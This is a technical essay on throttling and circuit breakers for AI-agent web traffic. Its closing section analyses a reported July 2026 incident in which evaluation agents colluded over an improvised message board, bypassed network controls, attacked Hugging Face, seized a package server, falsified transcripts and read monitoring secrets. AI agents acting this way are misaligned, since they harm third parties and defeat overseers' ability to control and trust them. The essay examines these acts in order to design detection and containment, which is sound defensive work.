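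Honest agents must also gain something by identifying themselves. If signed requests get a strict limit and unsigned ones pass as human, operators will stop signing. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, describe how Cloudflare tries to reward honesty. A bot gets verified status if it declares itself truthfully, and loses that status if it abuses the trust. Cloudflare planned a feature for late 2026 that would let sites queue well-behaved bots instead of refusing them.

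The same plan includes random responses for suspected malicious bots, because a bot's developer can study a consistent refusal and find a way around it. But legitimate agents need a clear reason for the refusal and a time to retry. If a gateway mistakes a resident's assistant for an attacker and gives it random responses, the assistant may retry more often.

### Making agents solve puzzles

A site could also require every agent, whoever runs it, to do some computation before granting access. In *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) propose a word puzzle for this. Each clue has a one-word answer, and the first letters of the answers spell the solution. In an easy example, the solution is "isles", and the clues lead to the epic about Troy (*Iliad*), the layering of social classes (*stratification*), the simplest geometric figure (*line*), a research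 method of anthropologists (*ethnography*) and the study of society (*sociology*).

Such a puzzle should take little effort to make and check but a lot to solve, and text-only agents should be able to attempt it. Older puzzles all have drawbacks. Agents can solve CAPTCHAs, which also need images. Proof-of-work puzzles make a computer do pointless arithmetic, which is quick for anyone with the right hardware. Ordinary software can solve logic puzzles. Programming tasks require the site to run a stranger's code, and hard science questions need experts to write them.

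A language model writes the puzzles in advance. It first produces samples, which several other models try to solve. A sample is labelled easy if all the models solve it and hard if only the strongest does. The language model then uses the labelled samples as examples to write many more puzzles from randomly chosen words and subjects, and each new puzzle is checked to make sure it has a solution. When an agent arrives, the site sends it one or more puzzles and compares its answers with the stored words.

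Kumar and colleagues measured cost in tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write and that providers charge for. They used the hardest puzzles:

| Type of model | Tokens to write a puzzle | Most tokens to solve one | Highest ratio | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 430 | 2,800 (Gemma) | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 4,900 | 46,000 (DeepSeek R1) | 9.2 | 6.4 |

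At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, 46,000 tokens cost about 9 cents. A resident using an assistant could easily afford that, but a company paying it for each of a million pages would spend $92,000.

The ratio holds only if the agent tries to solve the puzzle. If the site never reuses puzzles, 600 agents could each request one every 30 seconds and ignore it. They would use up 1,200 puzzles a minute, which took nearly 6 million tokens to write, while doing almost no work themselves. Reusing puzzles avoids this but lets attackers collect the answers.

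Models that use few tokens could also guess. On puzzles of mixed difficulty, OpenAI's GPT-4o used about 400 tokens per attempt and was right 37% of the time, which works out to about 1,100 tokens per correct answer. The stronger o3 was right 61% of the time but used 4,500 tokens per attempt, or about 7,400 per correct answer. Requiring three correct answers in a row would raise GPT-4o's expected token use to about 12,000, if its attempts are independent.

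**The puzzles are much harder for people than for agents.** Ten volunteers tried them without AI help, and agents tried them on a website and through tool calls.

| Who | Passed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| People without internet access | 2 of 10 | 11 min 30 s |
| People with internet access | 6 of 10 | 11 min |
| Agent on the website, o3-mini | 10 of 10 | 2 min 35 s |
| Agent on the website, o3 | 10 of 10 | 4 min 50 s |
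| Agent through tool calls, o3-mini | 10 of 10 | 30 s |
| Agent through tool calls, o3 | 10 of 10 | 17 s |

Kumar and colleagues count this as a strength, because attackers can't cheaply hire people to solve the puzzles. But the town must not give a puzzle to a resident who only wants an appointment. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting people in through a login or a proof from their device, so the town would still need some form of identification. Puzzles that only strong models can solve would also shut out assistants that run on small, cheap models.

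For the appointment site, the effect depends on how often an agent has to solve a puzzle. If one solution opens a whole session, the 600 agents are delayed once and then continue at 20 requests a second. If every page load needs a new solution, the puzzle-solving times on the website would limit 600 agents using o3-mini to about 4 requests a second, which the site could serve. An agent that takes 17 seconds to solve a puzzle through tool calls could solve the next one during its 30-second wait, so the load wouldn't fall.

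The tests used models up to o3 and Claude 3.7, from the first half of 2025. o3 solved about 30% of the hardest sample puzzles, and GPT-4o and o3-mini solved none. The leading models of late 2026 are far stronger and would probably solve most of them, so the puzzles are now a weaker barrier. They could still force agents to spend computation, but probably less than before, since a model that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer attempts. Harder puzzles would increase the computation again, but they would also be more difficult for small models and people.

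Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that writing the puzzles still costs more than they would like, and they expect large companies to offer puzzles as a service. They also concede that the method deliberately increases energy use on both sides.

### Combining the two counts

The operators know what their agents are trying to do, and the town knows how much traffic its site receives in total and how much it can serve. They could combine this knowledge by pre-allocating shares, as an operator does among its own gateways. The town would divide 4 requests a second among the five operators, and each operator's gateway would keep to its share. The gateway could send some agents' requests first, for example those for a resident with a deadline before those for a routine check.

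Each operator would have to identify itself with a signature and state how many residents are waiting. Otherwise an operator with ten users would get as large a share as one with five hundred. Operators would be tempted to exaggerate, though the town could later compare their claims with the bookings residents made. The town would have to reveal roughly how much traffic its site can take, which is also useful to an attacker. Neither side would need to share residents' names or their instructions to the agents.

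Stopping harmful actions would require operators to disclose more. If cancellations suddenly rose, the town would need to ask an operator whether residents had requested them, and the operator would need a record linking each cancellation to a user's instruction. The task identifier in the gateway's log could provide that link without revealing the instruction, but the town would still have to trust the operator's answer.

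A company that runs gateways on both sides could compare the counts directly. AWS, for instance, sells both a gateway for agents and a firewall for websites. The operators and the town would then have to disclose less to each other. But the company would hold a record of which operators' agents visit which sites, and one fault at the company could disable the controls on both sides.

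## What goes wrong after a stop

When a gateway stops 600 agents, their tasks are still unfinished. The agents may try again, and their retries can keep the site overloaded long after the original burst. They may turn to another service and overload that one. If they can tell that a stop is coming, they may rush to act before it. Anyone who knows what trips the breaker can also trip it on purpose to shut other people out. Engineers have studied retries for years, and the remedies are widely used. Much less is known about the other three problems with AI agents, and most of what follows about them is inferred from older systems, including stock markets.

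### How one request becomes 81

Suppose the town's site is overloaded and refuses a booking. The tool server makes three attempts before it reports a failure to the gateway. The gateway also makes three attempts, each of which sets off three more at the tool server. The agent's software tries the gateway three times, and the model calls the tool three times in total because each call fails. The site receives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 requests for one appointment.

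Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, gives a similar example in which four attempts at each of three layers produce 64 requests. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, gives one in which three attempts at each of five layers produce 243.

These are worst cases, in which every attempt fails. If a share *p* of attempts fails and each layer retries up to *n* times, one layer makes on average 1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *pⁿ* attempts per request. With *d* layers, the load on the last one is at most

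(1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *pⁿ*)^*d*

times the original, according to *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026). For two retries at each of four layers, that is 1.5 times when a tenth of attempts fail, 9.4 times when half fail, and 81 times when all do. Retries therefore add little load on a good day and a great deal on a bad one.

Both companies recommend retrying at only one layer. Google's servers return an "overloaded; don't retry" error to signal that the layers above should not retry. An agent adds another layer, which may retry anyway because the model processes the error as text and selects the next action.

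### When the overload outlasts its cause

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes failures that persist after their trigger is gone. A feedback loop, most commonly retries, keeps the system overloaded. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Another program interferes and cuts the server's capacity to 600. Requests time out, clients retry, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load remains at 1,400.

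The same researchers searched hundreds of public incident reports and found that these failures are widespread. They studied 22 such failures at 11 organisations and found that retries sustained more than half of them. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the preceding decade were failures of this kind. The outages most often lasted between 4 and 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. In more than half of the cases, engineers had to shed load, for instance by dropping requests, before the system recovered.

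Huang and colleagues also prove that a system can't get stuck if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the largest factor by which retries and other feedback can multiply the work. The appointment site can serve 5 requests a second. If every visitor makes up to three attempts, the safe load is 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7 requests a second. The site normally gets 2 a second, so it is at risk even though it uses less than half its capacity.

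Suppose the 600 agents overload the site and the operator's breaker stops them all. A queue has already built up, and residents who visit the site by hand wait so long that they reload the page twice. Their 2 requests a second become 6, which is more than the site can serve, so it may stay down even after the agents are gone. To restore service, the town would have to admit fewer than 1.7 new requests a second until the queue clears, or drop the queue.

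Retries can prevent an AI service from recovering after an overload. In a November 2026 experiment, Zhang and Wang (2026, *Cancellation Is Not Enough*) ran language models on a single graphics processor and sent them calls at 60% of capacity, interrupted by a 107-second overload at 2.7 times capacity. Clients gave up on an attempt after two minutes and retried up to three times. With retries off, the main model's service returned to normal eight to nine minutes after the overload. With retries on, none of the calls that arrived in the 12 minutes after the overload got an answer. Clients attempted each call four times, which raised the load to 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 times capacity, so the model could not catch up.

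Zhang and Wang tried having the server drop each call as soon as the client gave up on it, but service never recovered, and at most 38% of the later calls got an answer. Retries went to the back of the queue, and the ones the server did start typically had less than half a second left before the client gave up again.

Retries can also keep a breaker from closing. If the gateway closes the breaker only after demand falls, but counts every refused attempt as demand, 600 agents that keep retrying will hold the breaker open indefinitely. Counting the different tasks that are waiting would be better.

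### Spreading out the return

The usual way to reduce retries is exponential backoff, in which a client waits longer after each failure, for example 30 seconds, then 60, then 120, up to some maximum. By itself, this does little to help when many clients fail at once. If the site refuses all 600 agents at nine o'clock, they all retry at 9:00:30 and, if they keep failing, again at 9:01:30 and 9:03:30.

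Without jitter, a random change to each wait, a stop only postpones the burst. If the breaker closes and releases all 600 agents at once, the site gets 600 requests and needs two minutes to work through them. If each agent instead sends its request at a random moment in the next 300 seconds, the site gets an average of 2 requests a second. More than 5 will arrive in the same second only about five times in those 300 seconds, and the site will catch up almost immediately.

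Jitter is enough when each agent needs only one request. If agents recheck the page every 30 seconds, the load grows by 2 requests a second every half-minute, and after a minute it reaches 6 a second, which is above the site's capacity again. Jitter spreads the requests out but doesn't reduce their number, so the gateway still has to stop readmitting agents at 150.

The gateway can assign the waits itself. If it gives every refused agent the same 60-second Retry-After value, they create a new burst a minute later, whereas a different value for each agent spreads the retries out. When slots are scarce, a queue would be fairer than random waits, which give the last free slot to whichever agent drew a short wait rather than to the resident who asked first.

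Even very experienced engineers can leave out jitter, the random delay that keeps programs from all retrying at once. On 12 June 2025, a faulty policy change crashed the system that checks quotas for requests to Google's cloud services, causing a worldwide outage. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a company whose checkout depended on those services, reproduces Google's incident report. Staff switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40 minutes. But in some large regions, the restarting programs had no jitter, so they all queried the same database at once and overloaded it. One region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, and engineers had to slow the restarts down by hand.

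According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, Amazon's software development kits use backoff with jitter and a retry quota by default. An operator that builds its agents on such kits gets both without extra work, but they cover only retries the kit itself makes, and a repeat attempt by the model counts as a new call.

### Budgets for retries

A retry budget caps retries as a share of all requests. Google's *Handling Overload*, another chapter of the handbook, describes two limits. Each request gets at most three attempts, and a client may retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its traffic. When most requests fail, the first limit alone lets traffic grow almost threefold, while adding the second holds the growth to about 10%. If all four layers in the booking example kept to such a budget, one request would become at most about 1.5 on average, since 1.1⁴ is 1.46.

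Amazon uses a token bucket for the same purpose. Clients retry freely while tokens remain, and at a fixed slow rate once they run out.

Budgets restore service by abandoning some of the work. In Zhang and Wang's tests, a 10% budget brought the service back, but many of the calls made during the overload never got an answer. For an agent, that can mean a failed task. A proxy did better by keeping the original call running after the client had given up and attaching the retry to it instead of starting a new call. Every call from the overload onward got an answer, though some were late. Cancelling abandoned calls immediately left nothing to attach the retry to, but waiting ten seconds before cancelling fixed the problem.

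The same method would suit the appointment site. A gateway that attaches a retried booking to the one already in progress saves the site some work and keeps the resident from getting two appointments.

### Refusing requests before they leave

Refusing a request takes a server some effort, so a site can be overloaded by refusals alone. Google's solution is to have clients refuse their own requests. Each client records how many requests its program has tried to make in the last two minutes and how many the server has accepted. It then refuses new ones at random, with the probability

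max(0, (*requests* − *K* × *accepts*) / (*requests* + 1))

*K* is usually 2, so nothing happens until the program has tried to make twice as many requests as the server accepts.

Suppose the 600 agents try to send 20 requests a second through their operator's gateway, and the site accepts 5 and refuses the rest. In two minutes that makes 2,400 requests and 600 accepts, so the formula gives (2,400 − 1,200) / 2,401, or almost one half. The gateway therefore refuses 10 requests a second and passes on 10, of which the site accepts 5. With *K* at 1.1, the gateway would pass on only 5.5 a second. Google generally prefers a *K* of 2, because the extra requests let clients find out sooner that the server has recovered.

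Unlike a breaker, this throttle never blocks the route completely, so it needs no waiting time or trial requests. It relaxes as the site accepts more requests, and the gateway doesn't need a figure for the site's capacity. Like a classical breaker, though, it would miss an agent whose cancellations all succeed.

The method belongs in the operator's gateway rather than in the agents' browsers, because Google warns that it may work badly for clients that send requests only now and then. If an agent checks the page every 30 seconds, its browser has only four requests on which to base its decision. The browser would refuse nothing if the site had accepted two of them, but would refuse four out of five new requests if the site had accepted none.

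### When the load moves somewhere else

An agent that can't book in its own town may try neighbouring ones. If the breaker turns away 20 requests a second and the agents spread evenly across three towns whose sites can also serve 5 a second each, each site gets about 6.7 a second, so the stop replaces one overloaded site with three.

Server engineers know this pattern well. In Google's example, one cluster of servers fails and its traffic moves to a second, whose load rises from 1,000 requests a second to 1,200, more than it can handle. The second cluster then fails too, and the failures can spread to the whole service within a couple of minutes.

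Many agent systems switch services by design. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a standard pattern in which the software around the model tries tools in order of preference and moves to the next after a timeout, an error or a rate limit, without needing to notify the model. In its example, the software tries a programming interface first, then scrapes the website, then uses a stored copy. Switching from the interface to scraping tends to add to the load on a site already under strain, since scraping a page usually takes more requests than one call to an interface. The router in *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* also finds the next available tool automatically, for instance by sending a text message when e-mail is down.

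Agents can also teach themselves to switch tools after a failure. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) examines notes that models write to themselves after a task. In one case, Mistral Large 4 chose the more reliable of two tools for synchronising a database, and the tool failed by chance. In its note, the model recommended switching immediately after any such failure, even to a less reliable tool. It singled out database lock timeouts, which often mean that too many programs are trying to use the same data. A fleet of agents sharing that note would respond to congestion by trying to reach the same data through another tool.

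No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much load moves from one service to another when a limit or breaker refuses agents. The nearest evidence is from *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026), which used a program placed between agents and their tools to return errors, delays and wrong results. After a failure, agents built with one framework next called a different tool in 68% of cases, compared with 33% for the other two frameworks. The software around the model, which operators can change, thus seems to make a large difference to how often agents switch tools.

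The experiment provides little evidence about displacement, though. It measured how well agents finished their tasks, and all the tools in a task belonged to the same server, so no load moved between services. Most of the faults were also permanent errors, which give an agent a better reason to look for an alternative than a request to wait a minute does.

*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that use several AI providers, comes closer to the mechanism but only simulates it. In the simulation, one provider fails and 100 agents switch at once to another that allows 15 requests a minute. Their first requests would take almost seven minutes to get through even if they were perfectly spaced. If the agents all retry every second, they repeatedly use up the limit.

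### Limits that follow the task

A separate breaker for each target can't detect displacement, because an agent refused at one site looks like a new visitor at the next. An operator could instead set one budget for the whole task. If a resident's request for an appointment comes with 40 page loads, the agent can use them all on one town's site or ten on each of four, but the budget doesn't reset after a refusal.

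Google already passes a deadline and a level of importance along with a request in this way. If the first server allows 30 seconds and uses 7, the next one gets 23. Every further request inherits the level of importance by default, so an overloaded server can drop the least important work first. A budget for actions would work like the deadline, except that an agent would have to divide what it has left among its helpers. Two servers can each have the same 23 seconds, but if two helpers each got the same 40 page loads, they could load 80 pages in total.

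A per-task budget looks straightforward to apply inside one operator's gateway, since the log already carries a task identifier. It is harder to apply when the task passes to another company's agent, which would have to honour a budget it has a strong incentive to ignore. Per-task budgets, like per-agent limits, leave the combined demand uncapped.

So the operator also needs a rule for the fleet. When the breaker for one town trips, the gateway could lower the limits for neighbouring towns in advance, or let only urgent tasks try elsewhere. Google makes a similar distinction for its own servers. If only a few are overloaded, clients should retry at once because they will probably reach a healthy one, but if most are, clients should stop retrying. The fleet rules suggested here are inference, as none of the gateways described earlier has a documented limit that follows a task from one service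 to another.

### China's stock market, January 2016

Stock exchanges have the longest experience with stops that everyone can anticipate. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved 5% from the previous day's close, trading would stop for 15 minutes. A 7% move would stop trading for the rest of the day.

Both thresholds tripped on the first trading day, 4 January. The index had fallen 5% by shortly after 1 p.m., and the fall reached 7% about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the first halt came less than 15 minutes after the opening and the second within about two minutes of the restart, so trading lasted roughly 15 minutes in all that day. The regulator suspended the mechanism that evening. Its spokesman said that the breaker hadn't been the main cause of the falls but had produced a "magnet effect",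 in which investors hurry to sell before a halt traps them and so trigger it.

The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam predicted in 1994 that traders who expect a trading halt to lock them out will trade earlier than they otherwise would, making prices swing more and the halt more likely. Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing later reached a similar conclusion with a model of market-wide halts.

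The evidence from real markets is mixed. On the Taiwan exchange, which limited how far each share could move in a day, researchers found that prices rose faster as they neared the upper limit, but saw only weak signs of a similar effect at the lower one, where a panic would show. A study of Spanish shares found no magnet effect. In March 2020, American exchanges halted trading four times after falls of 7%, and an industry working group found no significant pull towards the threshold on those days.

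China's circuit breaker is less clearly to blame for the falls than its reputation suggests. There was bad economic news on both days, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. On 26 January, with no breaker in force, the index still fell by about 6%. But the speed of the second fall on 7 January does look like traders rushing to sell before the market closed. The design encouraged this, because the threshold for closing the market for the day was only two percentage points beyond the threshold for a short pause. The American thresholds are 7%, 13% and 20%, and none of the falls in March 2020 reached the second.

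### Would agents rush too?

The analogy holds when agents compete for something scarce and can tell how close the stop is. Suppose the gateway stops bookings after 60 in an hour, and an agent learns that 55 have gone through while its user is still deciding between Tuesday and Thursday. The agent's best move is to book both days now and cancel one later. If a few other agents do the same, their spare bookings trip the breaker. The draft headers that report how much of a client's quota remains would supply this information if all agents shared one quota.

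Agents differ from investors in other respects. A falling price gives investors a reason to sell, but one agent loading a page doesn't give other agents a reason to load it. Investors can watch the index, while agents normally can't find out the gateway's total. An operator can also give its agents instructions about waiting and hold their requests if they ignore those instructions, which an exchange can't do with its traders. A rush therefore seems unlikely for ordinary browsing but plausible for bookings, tickets and purchases, though nobody appears to have tested this with AI agents.

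Precautions are easy to take in any case. The gateway can show each agent only its own allowance, not the shared count. It can hold a place for each waiting task, so that an agent loses nothing by waiting. It can also slow bookings well before it stops them, for example by holding each one for a minute once there have been 30 in the hour. This gives a person some time to check what is happening before the breaker trips.

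### Tripping a breaker on purpose

The last of these problems is that if a control stops everyone when a count gets too high, anyone who can raise the count can trigger the stop. Account lockouts have the same problem, because a stranger can lock someone out by repeatedly entering the wrong password.

Suppose the town's gateway blocks all traffic for a minute after more than 50 requests in ten seconds. Ordinary visitors send 20 of those, so an attacker needs to add only 31 to trigger the block. By repeating this about once a minute, he can keep the site closed almost all the time. Without the breaker, he would have to overload the site itself, which would take more than 3 requests a second on top of the usual 2. That is at least 180 a minute, nearly six times as many as he needs with the breaker in place.

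Making the breaker wait longer after each trip, as Chromium's old throttle did, helps calm retries, but it also lets an attacker keep the site closed with even fewer requests. With a wait of 15 minutes, 31 requests would close the site for that long.

Someone could trip a breaker for personal advantage as well as for sabotage. If the breaker blocks only agents, a resident who wants the best slot could trip it ten seconds before booking opens at nine, then book by hand while everyone else's assistants wait.

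How much one attacker can shut off depends on the grouping key. The table assumes five operators with 120 agents each, 20 agents per credential, and an attacker who controls one agent. The third column shows what each breaker would count in ten seconds if all 600 agents checked the page every 30 seconds. The last column shows the highest threshold each breaker could have while keeping the total within the site's capacity.

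| Breaker counts by | Agents one attacker can shut off | Count in 10 seconds during the burst | Threshold needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | All 600 | 200 | 50 |
| Operator | 120 | 40 | 10 |
| Credential | 20 | About 7 | Fewer than 2 |
| Agent | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 every two minutes |

With a threshold of 50, only the breaker for the whole target catches the burst, but a single attacker can also trip that breaker and block everyone. Per-credential breakers limit the damage to 20 agents. To protect the site, though, they would have to trip at the second request in ten seconds, which would stop an agent partway through any multi-page form.

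Narrow keys also protect people less than the table suggests. If the town identifies operators by the name their software gives, an attacker can use a competitor's name and get all of that competitor's agents blocked. Signed requests prevent this, but they don't help against the planted instructions that Shapira and colleagues tested, because the unwanted requests then come from other people's agents with valid credentials. One popular page with such instructions could trip the breakers of all five operators.

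A gateway can avoid part of the dilemma by counting requests per target to detect a burst and per sender to decide whom to stop. When the count for the target gets too high, the gateway looks for senders making far more requests than the rest. The attacker's agent, with 31 requests in ten seconds, stands out among visitors who send one or two. Blocking it brings the total back to 20 without affecting the other visitors. This is close to Google's rule that in an overload only the customers exceeding their share should get errors. Those shares can add up to more than the service can handle, because customers rarely all reach their limits at once.

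When 600 agents each send the same modest amount of traffic, no sender stands out, and the gateway should slow them all to 4 requests a second instead of stopping them. Causing even that slowdown would take enough traffic to overload the site anyway, so the control no longer gives an attacker an advantage.

Slowing down a run of wrong cancellations only makes it last longer, so the breaker has to stop harmful actions. An attacker could exploit this by booking ten appointments and cancelling them all within a minute, which would trip the breaker and keep it open until a member of staff had checked what happened. The town could block a single account if all the cancellations came from it, and stop everyone only if they came from several residents' accounts. The breaker would then react more slowly to a real fault. Residents could still cancel by telephone while it was open.

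## A test on the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the attack as the most severe activity of this kind that the company had found from its models as of September. Neither company has described a circuit breaker that was in place at the time, so we can only infer what one would have done from the published times and counts.

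### What the agents did

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the test, ExploitGym, in which each agent has to find and use a flaw in a piece of software. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them contacted each other through a message board they had improvised on the internal server that supplied their software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Agents bypassed the network controls, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

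### 27 June: a port sweep

Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it wasn't allowed to. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for one that answers on a given channel. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and noticed that agents were using the package server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

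A limit on new contacts would probably have tripped, since a sweep tries many destinations in a short time. But the staff who let the run continue might also have reset the breaker or exempted ExploitGym from it, because scanning is a normal part of a hacking test. An exemption that covered only the practice machines assigned to each agent would have kept the limit in place for all other machines. Once the breaker tripped, somebody would also have had to decide to restart the run, rather than decide to stop it.

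### 4 July: the package server goes down

Late on 4 July, sustained heavy traffic from the agents made the package server unavailable. This is the only event in the incident that a classical circuit breaker is designed to handle. A breaker in front of the server that monitored errors or slow responses would very likely have tripped, and a volume limit might have tripped earlier.

But a breaker could have made matters worse. It was only by trying to restore the server that OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. If a breaker had refused requests for a minute, tested the server and closed again, the server might have kept running and the intrusion might have stayed hidden. An operator therefore needs to find out why a breaker tripped, even when the service recovers by itself.

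### 7 July: the restart

OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents reached the internet again. The new message board opened that afternoon.

In circuit-breaker terms, OpenAI went from open to closed without a half-open state. A trial with 50 agents would have taken few resources, but its result would have depended on the choice of tasks. OpenAI later found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved. A trial on those 198 would have had a fair chance of reproducing the behaviour, while a trial on easy tasks might have shown nothing. Nobody had done this analysis by 7 July, though responders knew which evaluation was involved.

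There was also a smaller signal on 6 July. Less than 12 hours after the rebuilt server came online, it refused three attempts to reach outside addresses. Three refusals is a tiny volume, but because the server had just been rebuilt to prevent exactly this, they would have been a good reason to keep the breaker open.

### 11 to 13 July: three actions a minute

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reports 17,613 recovered actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, an average of 2.7 a minute over nearly 108 hours. The daily totals come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

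| Day | Actions | Average per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 2.9 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 0.8 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 5.3 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 2.7 |
| 13 July, until 14:14 | 1,130 | 1.3 |

About two-thirds of the actions happened on 11 and 12 July. OpenAI says the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, so the actions of the first two days came before the break-in.

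Even on the busiest day, the average was one action every 11 seconds. The town's appointment site, which can serve 5 requests a second, could have handled that. Daily totals can hide a short peak, but if all 7,677 actions had come within a single hour, they would still have averaged only 2.1 a second. An action can cause several requests, so the request rate was probably higher, but many of the actions took place between machines inside Hugging Face and never crossed its network edge.

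A circuit breaker based on total request volume at Hugging Face's edge would almost certainly not have tripped. At an illustrative 1,000 requests a second, the number of requests per minute would have a standard deviation of about 245, even if they arrived independently at a constant average rate. The agents' extra 5.3 requests a minute would take about 13 days to add up to three standard deviations of the total count, and the agents were inside for about two and a half days. Real traffic also rises and falls with the time of day, which would make the extra requests even harder to detect.

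An error-rate breaker with a ten-second window and the usual minimum of 20 results would not have tripped, because at 5.3 actions a minute the window contains about one action. Most of the actions failed, according to Hugging Face's account in Fortune (2026), and a one-hour window would have contained about 320 actions on 11 July. That would have been enough to trip a breaker if the gateway could have grouped them, but grouping would have been difficult because they came from many short-lived environments. An action can also achieve nothing and still get a normal response from the site, so the breaker might not count it as a failure.

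### Signals that mean more together

A combination of individually weak signals flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to sort through security data and look for related signals. SANS's *SEC536*, a course page from a security training organisation, describes the early reconnaissance as low-confidence probes, each below the threshold for passing on an alert.

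Alerting staff only when several alarms go off together reduces false alarms. In a made-up example, 10,000 healthy machines each have three kinds of alarm, and each alarm has a 1% chance of going off in any hour. Staff alerted to every alarm would get about 300 false alarms an hour. If the alarms are independent, staff alerted only when all three go off on the same machine in the same hour would get a false alarm about once every four days. In practice the improvement is smaller because the alarms aren't fully independent, since a software update can set off several at once.

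Accounts differ on how well this worked. In its July disclosure, Hugging Face says that correlating signals revealed the compromise. According to noze's summary of the later timeline, several security tools produced signals, but nothing combined them during the attack, and the alerts didn't get the priority they needed. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says the system connected the signals but failed to alert the on-call team, which fits most of this. The agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face worker at 16:07 on Saturday 11 July, and their last recorded action came 46 hours later, on Monday, after staff had cut network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

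A breaker could have acted on the combined signal without waiting for a person. One at Knight Capital could likewise have acted when nobody read the warning e-mails. How much to disconnect is a separate choice. A fairly uncertain signal would justify disconnecting one data-processing worker, which does little harm if others can take over its work. Hugging Face would want much better evidence before disconnecting the whole platform, because that would lock out all its users.

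A breaker can also trip on a single attempt to use a decoy credential. The decoy has no legitimate use, so any attempt is strong evidence of an intruder. SANS recommends decoys because agents can't easily tell them from the real thing. On 10 July, agents found 14 exposed credentials of Hugging Face users and checked what those accounts could do. If one of the 14 had been a decoy, that check could have tripped a breaker the day before the break-in.

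### Whose agents were they?

Most of the tests so far depend on the gateway identifying who is acting. OpenAI had given many of its research jobs the same credential for the package server, so a gateway could only have blocked all of them together, as with a shared signing key. OpenAI did something close to this on 5 July, when it shut down the server and revoked the agents' credentials.

With separate credentials, the breaker could have used a much better test, the number of agents leaving messages on the package server. Agents working alone have no reason to leave messages there, so that number is normally zero. Within a few hours of the first message on 8 July, more than 50 agents had joined the board and sent over a thousand messages. A breaker set to trip at, say, ten such agents would probably have stopped the board on its first evening, provided that the gateway could tell a message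 from an ordinary request. Total traffic would have been a poor substitute, because the 70,000 messages and files average only about nine a minute, which could easily go unnoticed while tens of thousands of agents were installing software.

Attribution was worse at Hugging Face because the agents were using other people's accounts. A breaker that counted actions by account would have attributed the agents' actions to the account owners. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but not which model they ran on. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.

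The credentials eventually connected the two investigations. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke some credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. A shared channel for reporting stolen credentials might have sped this up. Signed requests would not have, because agents that leave by an unapproved route have no reason to sign anything.

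### When the agents control the gateway

The package server was itself a kind of operator-side gateway, because agents were supposed to get outside software through it and had no direct route. Once the agents had administrator control of the server, a breaker running on it could not have protected anything, because they could have changed the breaker's settings.

A breaker on a separate machine, outside the agents' control, could still have monitored the server. It would not have needed to identify the agent behind a request, which it couldn't have done anyway. A package server has to contact only a short list of software sources, so its first connection to anywhere else would have been enough reason to cut the server off. The breaker would have missed any traffic that left by another route, so OpenAI would also have needed a similar check at the edge of the whole network.

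The breaker also has to get its counts from a source the agents can't write to. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors finally read. Even so, counts from network equipment are a safer basis for tripping the breaker than an agent's own record of its actions.

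Monitoring tools can also be exposed. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of the tool that had raised the alarm that day.

### 19 July: five and a half hours

The tool raised that alarm at 12:03 for unusual identity-related activity by the package server. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier, and agents were moving through OpenAI's own systems. They read the secrets at 14:43 and took over the machine running the server at 15:59. OpenAI's responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alarm.

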